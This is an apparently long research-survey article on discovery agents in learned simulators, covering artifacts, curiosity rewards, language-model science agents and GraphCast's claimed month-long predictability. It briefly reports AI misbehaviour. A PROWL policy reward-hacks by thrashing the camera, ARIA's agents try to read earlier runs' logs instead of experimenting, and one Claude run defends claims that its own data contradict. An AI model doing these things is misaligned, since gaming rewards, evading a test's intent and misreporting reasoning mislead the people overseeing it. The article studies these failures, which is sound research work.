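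If the ensemble disagrees about a state, which suggests a gap in the agent's knowledge, the agent goes there and records what really happens. The networks train on the new record, their predictions move closer together, and the bonus falls. If the world model had predicted something impossible, the new data would help correct it.

In a frozen emulator, the agent never acts in the real system and nobody updates the networks, so the state on which the networks disagree most never changes. More optimization only brings the agent closer to that state.

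Surprise can fade even in a frozen emulator, because the second network continues to train and learns to predict the artifact. The agent then moves on and may find another one. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends an exploration bonus that fades to zero once the agent has learned the local dynamics. In a frozen emulator, a fading bonus shows only that the second network has learned the emulator's dynamics, including its mistakes.

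There is good evidence that curiosity works when the agent can collect real data. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared 24 exploration rewards. The agents earned these rewards in imagined rollouts, but the networks that calculated the rewards trained on real experience, and the agents kept acting in the environment. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools, the best reward combined novelty within one game with novelty over the agent's whole history. An agent that explored with this reward and then spent 500,000 steps learning the game's actual goals scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch and trained for the same number of steps.

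Keller and colleagues also tested the effect of training a policy longer in a frozen world model. In Craftax, going from 5,000 training updates to 50,000 improved the policy's initial performance, but 500,000 brought no further improvement. Longer training also made the agent worse at learning from new experience afterward, and much worse at 500,000 updates. They suggest that the model represented familiar situations well but lacked the events needed for further progress, so the policy became committed to what the model already contained.

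This is only indirect evidence about discovery agents, because the frozen-model training rewarded success at the game rather than anomalies. The effect also depended on the task. In another test, a simulated two-legged robot explored in a standing task and then learned to run from camera images. More training in the frozen model improved both its initial performance and its later learning.

Automated science often lacks this kind of correction. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that most scientific benchmarks provide no feedback from physical experiments to the computational model. It also recommends training AI scientists with scientific simulations as verifiers. This could work well with a reliable solver, but if the verifier is a learned simulator, the agent could earn reward for claims that are true only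 of the simulator.

### How many reported anomalies would be real?

Even a very accurate emulator can produce more artifacts than discoveries, because real anomalies are rare. In an example with invented numbers, an agent examines 1,000,000 states, 10 of which contain a real anomaly, and detects nine of the 10. The emulator produces an artifact in 0.1 percent of the other states, or about 1,000 of them.

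The agent finds 9 real anomalies and about 1,000 artifacts, so about 0.9 percent of its reports are real. Detecting all 10 real anomalies would barely raise this share. Reducing the artifact rate tenfold would raise it to about 8 percent. For half the reports to be real, artifacts would have to occur in about 9 states per million.

The example assumes that the emulator can represent the real anomalies. If the agent is looking for departures from the known equations and the emulator learned only from a solver for those equations, then every anomaly the agent reports is an artifact, unless it happens to match a real one by coincidence.

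Whether it helps to check only the largest anomalies depends on whether artifacts or real effects are more common at extreme sizes. Suppose all 1,009 anomalies have a size of at least 1, and consider how many of each kind exceed a given size. In one version of the example, the number of artifacts falls in proportion to 1/size, while the number of real anomalies halves with each additional unit of size. In the other version, the two patterns are swapped.

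| Minimum size | Share real if artifacts have the longer tail | Share real if real anomalies have the longer tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 32% |

At a minimum size of 10, the first version leaves about 100 artifacts and, on average, 0.02 real anomalies. The second leaves about 2 artifacts and 0.9 real anomalies.

This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a strong version for scores that add an independent error to a true value. Suppose the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning roughly that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the minimum score rises, the average true value of the candidates above it eventually returns to the average for all candidates.

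F − G decomposes in the same way for a single quantity such as energy, where W − G is the true value and F − W is the error. If the theorem's conditions held, the states with the most extreme scores would, on average, depart from the law no more than randomly chosen states.

The problem is much milder when the errors have lighter tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value declines very slowly as selection becomes stricter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the case where the true value has the heavier tail "benign", because optimization remains useful.

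Emulator errors may have a heavier tail than real anomalies, because physical limits restrict how extreme a real flow can become but don't limit an emulator's output, as the blow-ups in Dai and colleagues' rollouts showed. However, this evidence comes from one emulator, and nobody has measured how the sizes of artifacts and real anomalies compare in an actual search for discoveries.

### When artifacts cost little

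The best reply to these concerns is that a discovery agent only has to suggest candidates. If someone checks each one, a false candidate uses up one check, and a single real discovery might justify a thousand checks. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly and argues that rigorous verification can turn surprising outputs into credible candidates for experiments. It cites automated searches that proposed physics experiments people first dismissed as impossible but later validated. A filter that rejected everything implausible would have removed those proposals too.

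Artifacts can also be useful because they show where the simulator needs more data. Dai and colleagues' emulator lasted far longer after training on the solver's outputs for states where it was likely to fail. A reward for ‖F − G‖ makes sense for this purpose, even though it can't find new physics in an emulator trained on the solver.

The reply is strongest when each check takes little time or computing. In the illustrative example, finding each real anomaly takes about 112 checks. If a check takes one second, all 1,009 checks take 17 minutes. If each takes 30 processor-core hours, as the wing calculations in *WingBench* did, all the checks take about 30,000 core hours. If each is a laboratory experiment and the laboratory runs one per day, they take almost three years. If the agent could check only 50 reports, chosen at random, it would have about a one in three chance of finding at least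 one real anomaly.

The check must also suit the kind of discovery the agent is looking for. A solver rejects any departure from its equations, whether real or an artifact, so a search for real departures needs experiments.

Finally, the results have to go back into the simulator's training data, or the agent may keep proposing variations on artifacts that someone has already rejected. But some artifacts make poor training data. Dai and colleagues collected states from up to 32 steps into their emulator's rollouts. When they added states from 64 and 96 steps in, the emulator started freezing again in every training run.

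## What have experiments with error-seeking and discovery agents found?

Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for prediction error can keep an agent watching noise, such as the television in Burda and colleagues' maze. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give a more natural example in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, where an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. Nobody could predict the position of every leaf, and the leaves are irrelevant to anything the agent does.

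### Remedies for noise-seeking

Pathak and colleagues measured surprise only in features of the image that relate to the agent's own actions. One network turns each image s into a list of numbers, φ(s). It learns to do this by guessing which action the agent took between two images, so it has no reason to keep track of the leaves. A second network predicts the features of the next image, and the reward is proportional to its squared error

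‖φ̂(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t+1))‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction. With this reward and no points from the game, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

The method helps less when the agent controls the noise. The agent controlled the television in that maze, and the television drastically slowed learning even with features learned this way. An artifact in an emulator may be similar, because an agent that chooses the starting state can produce the artifact at will. The features also leave out real phenomena that the agent can't influence, including nearly all of those studied in astronomy.

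Other remedies are to reward ensemble disagreement or *learning progress*, the improvement in the agent's predictions. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes the reward for learning progress as

log p(s | new parameters) − log p(s | old parameters)

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the observed state s. If training raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. For a fair coin the probability stays at 0.5, so the reward is zero.

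In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Researchers have since tried several approximations. Bhaskara and Wang tested Schmidhuber's two original rewards in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells were learnable because each showed the same pattern whenever the agent returned. The world model's average error on these cells was 7.1 with the reward for raw error and 2.9 with the other reward, which was apparently for falling error.

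Rewarding raw prediction error can mislead an agent even without noise. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) had simulated robot arms collect images to train a vision network. This reward favored large movements, because they change the image more and are harder to predict. The researchers therefore used a second network to estimate the expected error in each situation, and rewarded the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected error, or zero if the actual error was smaller. For example, a wide swing with expected and actual errors of 4 would earn nothing, while a small movement with an expected error of 1 and an actual error of 2 would earn 0.69.

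The baseline agents were rewarded only for finding images that the vision network reconstructed badly. Adding a reward for raw prediction error reduced the vision network's final error by 6.8 percent, and adding the adjusted reward reduced it by 14.5 percent.

Rewarding learning progress also has problems. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a network's error can stay level, or even rise, while the network is still learning. A reward based on the change in error is then zero or negative, so an agent might leave just before its predictions would have improved. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* examines networks that adapt by reading past observations in their input, with their parameters fixed. Language-model agents usually adapt this way during an experiment. The paper shows that, in general, learning progress can't be calculated from such a network's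 prediction errors, because the calculation requires the network's error on an observation it has already seen.

Rewards for gaining information can trap an agent too. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a fair die. The agent learns which of six sides came up on each throw, so it earns the same reward for the thousandth throw as for the first. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and thinks changing the agent probably can't prevent it. He proposes giving agents limited energy, so that they eventually have to leave the toy to find more, but does not report a test of this.

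### Rewarding a policy for a world model's errors

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy directly for finding situations that a world model predicts wrongly. Their world model, a video network with about 1.3 billion parameters, learned from recordings of people looking for caves in Minecraft. It predicts the video that follows from some recent video and the player's actions.

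The policy plays the real game. The world model then receives the beginning of the recording and all the actions, and predicts the rest. The program scores the recording by how badly the prediction matches it:

score = z(regret) + λ · z(motion error) + change in regret

*Regret* is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and real video, calculated on a compressed version of the frames. Motion error compares how each pixel moves from one frame to the next in the two videos. It catches a model that freezes while the player turns, even if the frozen picture looks realistic. The function z gives the number of standard deviations a value is above the average for stored recordings, and λ sets the weight of motion error. The last term lowers a recording's score as the model learns to predict it.

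Suppose a recording's regret is 2 standard deviations above average, its motion error is 1 standard deviation above average, λ is 0.25, and regret has fallen by 0.1 since the last update. Its score is then 2 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 2.15. The program keeps up to 256 recordings, discarding the lowest-scoring ones, and regularly retrains the world model on equal parts of these recordings and human play. The paper is inconsistent about the policy's reward, which is the full score in the main text but only the regret in the description of the algorithm.

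A policy with this reward could do things that no player would do, just because the world model has never seen them. Training therefore subtracts a penalty

c · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is an existing Minecraft policy that first learned from videos of people playing. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL, is zero when both policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. If the reference policy chooses equally between two actions and the new policy chooses one of them 90 percent of the time, KL is about 0.37. The penalty is then 0.18 when c is 0.5, and 0.55 when c is 1.5.

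The researchers varied c and λ and found three kinds of behavior.

| Penalty weight c | Motion weight λ | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Thrashed the camera |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | Found the most new combinations of actions |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | Stayed closer to human play and found fewer new combinations |

With the weakest penalty, the policy's camera speed rose late in training to about twice that of the stable runs. The world model predicted fast camera movement badly, so the policy earned a high reward, but training the world model on these recordings did little to improve its predictions elsewhere. This is reward hacking rather than model exploitation, because the score correctly measured real errors in the world model, though they weren't worth fixing. A discovery agent rewarded for disagreement could likewise keep reporting variations on whichever disagreement is easiest to produce.

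To test whether searching for errors helped, Güzel and colleagues trained a baseline with the same amount of computing but took its extra recordings from the reference policy, which did not search for errors. The table compares the models on 300 recordings of people doing three tasks absent from the training data, such as building a village house. The PROWL results are for the version with c = 1.0 and λ = 0.10.

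| Measure | Before extra training | Baseline | PROWL | PROWL compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, all recordings | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 | −2.5% |
| Motion error, all recordings | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 | −3.9% |
| Regret, hardest tenth | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 | −1.6% |
| Motion error, hardest tenth | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 | −6.9% |

The baseline achieved about 70 percent of PROWL's reduction in motion error, so most of that improvement came from extra training rather than the search. The paper reports that PROWL's advantage widens on the hardest recordings, which is true for motion error but not for regret.

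The advantage was larger on unusual behavior. PROWL's motion error was 9.1 percent lower than the baseline's on 27 action combinations that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the baseline's recordings. The version with the strongest penalty had 8.9 percent less motion error than the baseline on failures that policies from other runs had found. Güzel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain some of these differences.

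PROWL needs access to the real game because it calculates regret by comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens in Minecraft after every action. An agent confined to a learned simulator has no real outcomes for this comparison, so it can't calculate regret and has to use an indirect signal such as surprise or ensemble disagreement. A version of PROWL for a physics emulator would need a run of the reference solver, or an experiment, for every trajectory it scores.

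### Searching for surprising hypotheses

Language-model agents look for discoveries by proposing hypotheses and writing code to test them. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists four features common to older research on curiosity: a predictive model that can learn, updates to that model during interaction, a reward for improving the model, and actions chosen to earn that reward. AutoDiscovery, Agarwal and colleagues' system, lacks the updates. It rewards changes in a language model's stated beliefs, but the model's parameters stay fixed.

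This reward is based on *Bayesian surprise*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's beliefs after a test and before it. During the search, each hypothesis receives a reward of 1 if the average belief crosses 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The system arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis builds on the results above it. To decide which branch to extend, it calculates

(surprises in the branch) / N + C √(2 ln N_parent / N)

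where N is the number of visits to the branch, N_parent is the number of visits to the point where it splits off, and C sets how much the search favors neglected branches. Suppose C is 1 and N_parent is 50. A branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28. One with no surprises in 2 visits scores 0 + 1.98 = 1.98, so the search tries that one next. Over many visits, the first term draws the search toward branches that keep producing surprises.

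With 500 hypotheses per dataset, this search found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than the alternatives and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. Agarwal and colleagues also tried rewards based on direct questions to the language model, then asked people with graduate training in science or engineering to judge the results.

| Reward | Share that people found surprising | Share that people found interesting |
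|---|---|---|
| Change of belief | 67% | 73% |
| Model says it is surprised | 11% | 76% |
| Model says it is interested | 15% | 74% |
| Model says the result is useful | 21% | 73% |

Measuring changes in belief was much better at finding surprises than the other methods, but people found its results no more interesting. On one dataset, reviewers judged about 98 percent of sampled experiments to be valid and correctly programmed. The tests used recorded data, so none of the surprises could be artifacts of a learned simulator.

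### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

Other agents run experiments in simulated worlds. *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) describes SciExplorer, a language-model agent that writes and runs code to study unfamiliar systems. It recovered equations of motion from the observed behavior of mechanical systems, and it also studied waves and quantum systems with many particles.

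When a simulated system follows familiar physics, a language model may recognize the law instead of discovering it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 22 worlds with altered physics. In some, gravity weakens with distance in an unfamiliar way. Others have invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. The agent places particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their positions with 5 percent noise. After several rounds of experiments, it must submit a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion.

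A model passes a world if its program's squared error on new particles is below 10 percent of the variance in their motion and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. A language model grades the explanation against a human-written guide. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and 50 percent within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 and 36 percent, and no open-weight model passed more than about 9 percent within five attempts. Both leading models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

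GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with a typical relative error of 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Opus 4.7, but it passed fewer worlds. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. Opus 4.7 did worse with few experiments, but its explanations kept improving, and it overtook GPT-5.5 at 16 rounds. An agent that settles on a law early could be especially vulnerable to artifacts, because it could fit an accurate formula to an artifact without looking for another explanation.

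The hardest worlds had hidden structure, such as invisible particles or three species of particle. Agents failed mainly because they experimented too little. One agent, for example, missed a force that varied over time because it had measured at too few moments. Wiemann and colleagues also cite an analysis of agents in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of their reasoning traces.

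The British research funding agency ARIA ran a similar test, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Its system, Albert, divides the work among several language-model roles. One proposes hypotheses, another decides which to test, and a third runs the experiment. ARIA placed Albert in five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five hidden rules that would be completely atypical on Earth, and Albert had up to 24 hours to find them with simulated instruments.

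GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three rules in ecology, genetics or physics. These figures are the best of three runs. ARIA did not deduct points for false rules, so the scores do not measure how often the agents reported them.

In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another.

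### Right-looking results from wrong reasoning

In *Position*, Eulig (2026) checked whether an agent's explanation matched its own data. The agent's task was to tell muons from electrons by the light they produce in ice, using Geant4, a standard program for simulating particles passing through matter. A muon travels in a straight line, and the part of its path that sends light toward the detector produces a sharp first burst a few nanoseconds wide. An electron's light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds.

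A good way to separate muons from electrons is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about 1 nanosecond of the first. In a typical case, at a distance of 10 meters, this share was 37 percent for muons and 17 percent for electrons. Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the task 20 times, five times with each of four sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Runs with a right-looking result and wrong reasoning |
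|---|---|
| Open-ended question | 3 of 5 |
| Five-step procedure that included looking for mistakes | 0 of 5 |
| Correct measure supplied | 0 of 5 |
| Partly false background information | 1 of 5 |

The three failures on the open-ended question had the same cause. Each agent measured the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of an event's total duration, instead of within a fixed time. At 10 meters this measure separated the particles well. In one comparison, the share was 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons. The agents wrongly concluded that electrons, rather than muons, produce the sharper first burst.

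The mistake was in the length of the window, which ended at the last photon. Suppose two events have identical 10-nanosecond bursts, but the last stray photon arrives after 20 nanoseconds in one and after 100 in the other. The first quarter of the window is 5 nanoseconds long in the first event, which covers about half the burst, and 25 in the second, which covers all of it. Electron events have many more photons, and therefore more late ones, which lengthen the window. At 25 meters, the difference between the particles disappeared.

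In the fourth failure, the agent correctly used its data to reject a false claim in the instructions, but then defended its own choice of measure with claims that the same data contradicted. It attributed a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds to the geometry of the muon's path, but the total spread it had measured at 10 meters was 6.73 nanoseconds.

The five-step procedure prevented this kind of failure but led to few discoveries. Four of the five agents that followed it used time windows of at least 5 nanoseconds, which blurred the first burst, and they discarded the measure as weak. When Eulig supplied the correct measure, all five agents used it successfully.

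Eulig also ran two other models and judged that 3 of their 8 runs produced results that looked right but rested on wrong reasoning. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8, perhaps because the full paper puts one run with an incorrect result in a separate category. With so few runs, these rates are rough estimates.

One of Eulig's proposed checks is to test the agent's claim under new conditions. This exposed the claims that were too general. In a learned simulator, this check would be harder to interpret because the new conditions might lie outside the training data. A true claim could then fail because the simulator is wrong there.

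### Exact simulators and learned ones

The simulators in these tests calculate results from written rules, not with a trained network. The DiscoverPhysics simulator integrates the hidden law to calculate each particle's motion, according to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which ran another agent on three of the DiscoverPhysics worlds. ARIA's staff wrote the rules of their worlds, and Geant4 uses established particle physics. A strange but repeatable effect that an agent finds in one of the invented worlds is almost certainly a consequence of that world's laws.

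These experiments therefore show how well agents reason about strange laws, but not how they handle artifacts. The two skills may even conflict. DiscoverPhysics tells agents that the laws of physics may differ from our own, which is good advice in its worlds but could encourage an agent in a learned simulator to accept an artifact as a law.

A search of the preprint literature found no direct test of a language-model discovery agent inside a learned simulator. DiscoverPhysics would be convenient for such a test. Researchers could train a network on trajectories from one of its worlds, let an agent experiment only in the network, and then check the agent's reported laws against the original program to count how many were artifacts.

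## Has optimization in a learned simulator appeared to break an accepted physical limit?

Optimization in a learned simulator has appeared to break the accepted limit on accurate weather forecasts, which meteorologists have long put at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for better starting conditions for GraphCast, Google's learned weather simulator, and found some that kept its forecasts accurate for about a month. Human researchers, not an autonomous agent, designed and ran this search, but an agent that got the same result would also need to determine whether it had learned something about the atmosphere or about GraphCast.

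### Why weather forecasts have a limit

Errors in forecasting the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in forecasting the clouds inside the storm double faster, and errors in forecasting the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Because these scales affect one another, an error about an eddy eventually spreads to the forecast of the whole storm. Edward Lorenz made this argument in 1969, and in a 1972 talk he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

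Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows how the argument leads to a fixed limit. Suppose a weather model predicts storms 7 days ahead, and its only fault is that it ignores everything smaller than its grid boxes. Halving the size of the boxes removes the largest of the ignored scales. But errors at the next scale down grow twice as fast, so the improvement is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

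7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

No grid, however fine, gets the forecast past day 14. This is a stronger claim than ordinary chaos would imply. If errors simply doubled every day, halving the initial error would always add another day, and good enough instruments would allow forecasts any number of days ahead.

The two-week figure is less firm than the argument. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 study that measured how fast errors grew in an early computer model of the atmosphere. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as Lorenz later acknowledged. In more recent simulations, the limit is about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether a finite limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion.

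### Searching for a better start

GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. It makes longer forecasts by rollout. Vonich and Hakim used a small version with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 kilometers at the equator. This version was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model.

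A forecast would normally start from the ERA5 state for that moment. Vonich and Hakim changed this state by gradient descent:

x(i+1) = x(i) − η ∂L/∂x(i)

Here x(i) is the starting state after i adjustments, η sets the step size, and L is the average squared difference between the forecast and the ERA5 data for the following days. The program therefore uses the actual weather from January 2 onward to adjust a forecast that starts on January 1. It first fitted two days of later weather, then extended this *window* three days at a time, because fitting a long period all at once is much harder.

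They repeated the search for every midnight and noon in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Ten days into the forecast, the squared error was 86 percent lower on average than in the *control*, the forecast from the unadjusted state, which means the typical error fell by about 63 percent. All 732 forecasts improved, with squared error falling by 77 to 91 percent. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so their size alone does not make them implausible.

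### How much of this is prediction?

Vonich and Hakim ran the search with two window lengths.

| | 14-day window | 32-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 732 | 61 |
| Days that the search fitted | 1 to 14 | 1 to 32 |
| Error matches the control again | Near day 30 | Around day 37 |

The claim of skill beyond 30 days comes from the longer window. Vonich and Hakim measured skill by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the normal seasonal height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere. This correlation stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days, and some skill remained statistically detectable until day 33.

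All of the useful skill lies inside the 32-day window, and detectable skill extends only one day past it. The search was scored on weather it had already used. The result shows that GraphCast can reproduce a month of real weather from one well-chosen starting state, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted that month.

The 14-day searches are more informative about prediction because the forecasts continued for weeks after the fitting stopped. Hakim (2025) said in a talk that "Errors grow like the control after optimization stops". The adjusted forecasts kept some advantage until about day 30, 16 days past the fitting window. An ordinary forecast started on day 14 from a nearly correct state might do about as well, so this part of the result seems compatible with the traditional limit. That comparison is an inference from the error curves, not a finding of the study.

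Nobody can use the method to forecast next month's weather, because it needs next month's observations. Only the average adjustment could be applied in advance. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of all 732 adjustments to the ordinary starting states, the error fell by just 1 to 2 percent over 30 days, and even that average came from the same year as the forecasts.

Precision is another obstacle. For windows longer than 14 days, the search needed finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers allow (about seven significant digits), so Vonich and Hakim switched to 64-bit numbers. Weather instruments are far less precise than this. *30-day forecast?* (Voosen, 2025), a news story in *Science*, also reported that outside experts were cautious about the adjusted starting conditions.

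Vonich and Hakim claim that good starting conditions exist, not that they have a usable forecast. They define the limit of predictability as the point after which adjusting the starting conditions no longer reduces the error. Lorenz's limit instead concerns how fast two almost identical states drift apart. Even under Lorenz's limit, a perfect model that started from the exact state of the atmosphere could stay correct indefinitely, because it would have no error to grow.

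But GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent individual clouds. In the traditional view, errors from the missing clouds should ruin any forecast after about two weeks, whatever its initial conditions. Vonich and Hakim therefore suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, and that the atmosphere may be predictable for longer than meteorologists thought.

### A good forecast from a wrong start

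Another possible explanation is that the search improves the forecast by introducing an error in the starting value that compensates for an error in the network. Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and rises by 1 each day, but a network predicts a rise of only 0.8. From the correct start, its prediction for day 10 is too low by 2. If a search can change only the starting value, the best fit to the ten days is a start of 11.1. The prediction is then 0.9 too high on day 1 and 0.9 too low on day 10, and the average squared error is 79 percent lower, even though the starting value is now wrong and the network still predicts the wrong daily rise.

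The adjustments to GraphCast's starting states show signs of both correcting real errors in the data and compensating for errors in the network. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Measurements from weather balloons suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so the search may have corrected a real error. But the adjustments also contain a faint outline of the mesh that GraphCast uses for its internal calculations, which must come from the network because the atmosphere has no such mesh.

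Vonich and Hakim ruled out some simpler explanations. A network can lower its squared error by predicting overly smooth weather, but for most quantities the adjusted forecasts varied about as much as the real weather until the last week, when they varied too much. Repeating the search on twelve cases from a different reanalysis gave equal or slightly larger improvements, so the result doesn't depend on scoring GraphCast against the dataset it was trained on.

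### Trying the same start in a second model

A starting state that is closer to the truth should also improve forecasts from other weather models. Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned simulator with a different design and 24-hour time steps. The improvement was largest on day 4, when the squared error was 21 percent lower than in Pangu-Weather's own control, compared with a 62 percent reduction for GraphCast on the same day. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

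In an earlier study of a single event, the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, Vonich and Hakim (2024) found that the adjusted start improved both models' forecasts about equally at ten days. They took this as a sign that GraphCast's own errors were not essential to the result, but the larger sample did not support this.

The test can't measure how much of GraphCast's improvement was real, so it doesn't show that the real share was about a third. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states that GraphCast uses, and it does not take vertical wind or rainfall as inputs. Its grid is also finer, so the researchers had to interpolate the adjusted states, which adds errors. For these reasons, a truly better starting state could lose some of its benefit in Pangu-Weather.

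The test can also pass a bad start. In the simple example, if a second network predicts a daily rise of 1.1, changing its start from 10 to 11.1 makes its average squared error about seven times larger, which exposes the bad start. If it instead predicts a rise of 0.85, the same change lowers its error by 70 percent, even though the start is just as wrong. The forecast improves only because both networks underestimate the rise. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both learned from ERA5, so they may well share some errors.

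Vonich and Hakim raise a related concern, that their search resembles the way researchers construct adversarial examples, which sometimes fool networks other than the one they were built for. They doubt that this explains their result, partly because an adversarial attack tries to increase a network's error and their search reduces it. That argument is weak, since the search for Darcy flow designs also minimized a mismatch and still produced adversarial examples. The large, physically coherent patterns in the adjustments are better evidence, because a purely adversarial search would be unlikely to produce them. Vonich and Hakim also found that even ten times as many steps brought little further improvement.

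They conclude that the adjustments partly improve the starting data and partly compensate for GraphCast's own errors. The results support this but do not show how large each part is.

### The missing butterfly effect

If small errors grow too slowly in GraphCast, the model could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig tested six learned weather simulators for this problem in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (June 2026). They started each simulator from five states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and compared the results with those of ICON, a conventional physics-based model.

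In the most detailed version of ICON, with a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometers, the variance among the five wind forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. The growth began in areas of rain and storms, then spread to larger scales. In Pangu-Weather and another simulator, Aurora, small errors grew at the same slow rate as large ones.

The differences did grow quickly at first in GraphCast, but probably because of rounding error, since graphics processors run these networks at reduced numerical precision. The differences appeared evenly across the map instead of where it was raining, and were about five times smaller when Selz and Craig ran GraphCast on an ordinary processor. In two other simulators, the fast growth disappeared completely when they changed the processor.

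A further test measured how far ahead each model could predict as the initial differences shrank. The forecast range leveled off at about 12 to 13 days in a version of ICON coarse enough to run for 45 days. It never leveled off in Pangu-Weather or Aurora, so in these simulators better measurements would extend forecasts without limit. In GraphCast it leveled off at about 15 days on a GPU and 17 on a CPU, but this result came from numerical noise and is not good evidence about the atmosphere.

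Selz and Craig blame the training data. The error in every reanalysis state is about a thousand times as large as the differences they tested, so a network trained on reanalysis has no examples of what happens to such small differences. They judge conventional models more reliable on this question and cite Vonich and Hakim for the alternative view.

These experiments are also limited because the main comparison used one starting date and the benchmark was a simulation. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one tiny change, so the evidence for the butterfly effect comes mostly from theory and conventional models.

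The weakness makes little difference to everyday forecasts, because errors in today's measurements are so large that the butterfly effect is negligible by comparison (Sidik, 2023, *AI meets its match*). The weakness becomes important when someone uses the simulator to study the limit itself.

Newer simulators that produce a range of possible forecasts have not clearly fixed the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them from the same date that Selz and Craig used. In all four, errors spread toward larger scales, as they should, but the simulators reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The clearest case was a version of NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based solver with a neural network. At a scale of about 400 kilometers, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the variance in a conventional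 set of forecasts and did not catch up. The other three provide weaker evidence because they began with about as much variance as the conventional set, which left little room for growth at that scale.

### A feature for forecasting and a bug for physics

A coarse simulator can be wrong about predictability and still make better forecasts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simple set of equations that imitates the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. Because the researchers knew the equations, they could measure the true rate of error growth.

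Twelve networks of the same design were trained on different amounts of detail. A network that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had no butterfly effect, and errors in it grew at about an eighth of the true rate. Anyone using it to study predictability would have found a limit much too far in the future. A network that saw all the variables at every time step came close to the true rate, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

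Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the coarse network learns the average effect of small-scale motion without reproducing its rapid error growth. This partly supports Vonich and Hakim's view by showing how a simulator with no clouds can still predict large patterns well. But it also makes such a simulator weaker evidence about the atmosphere's own limit.

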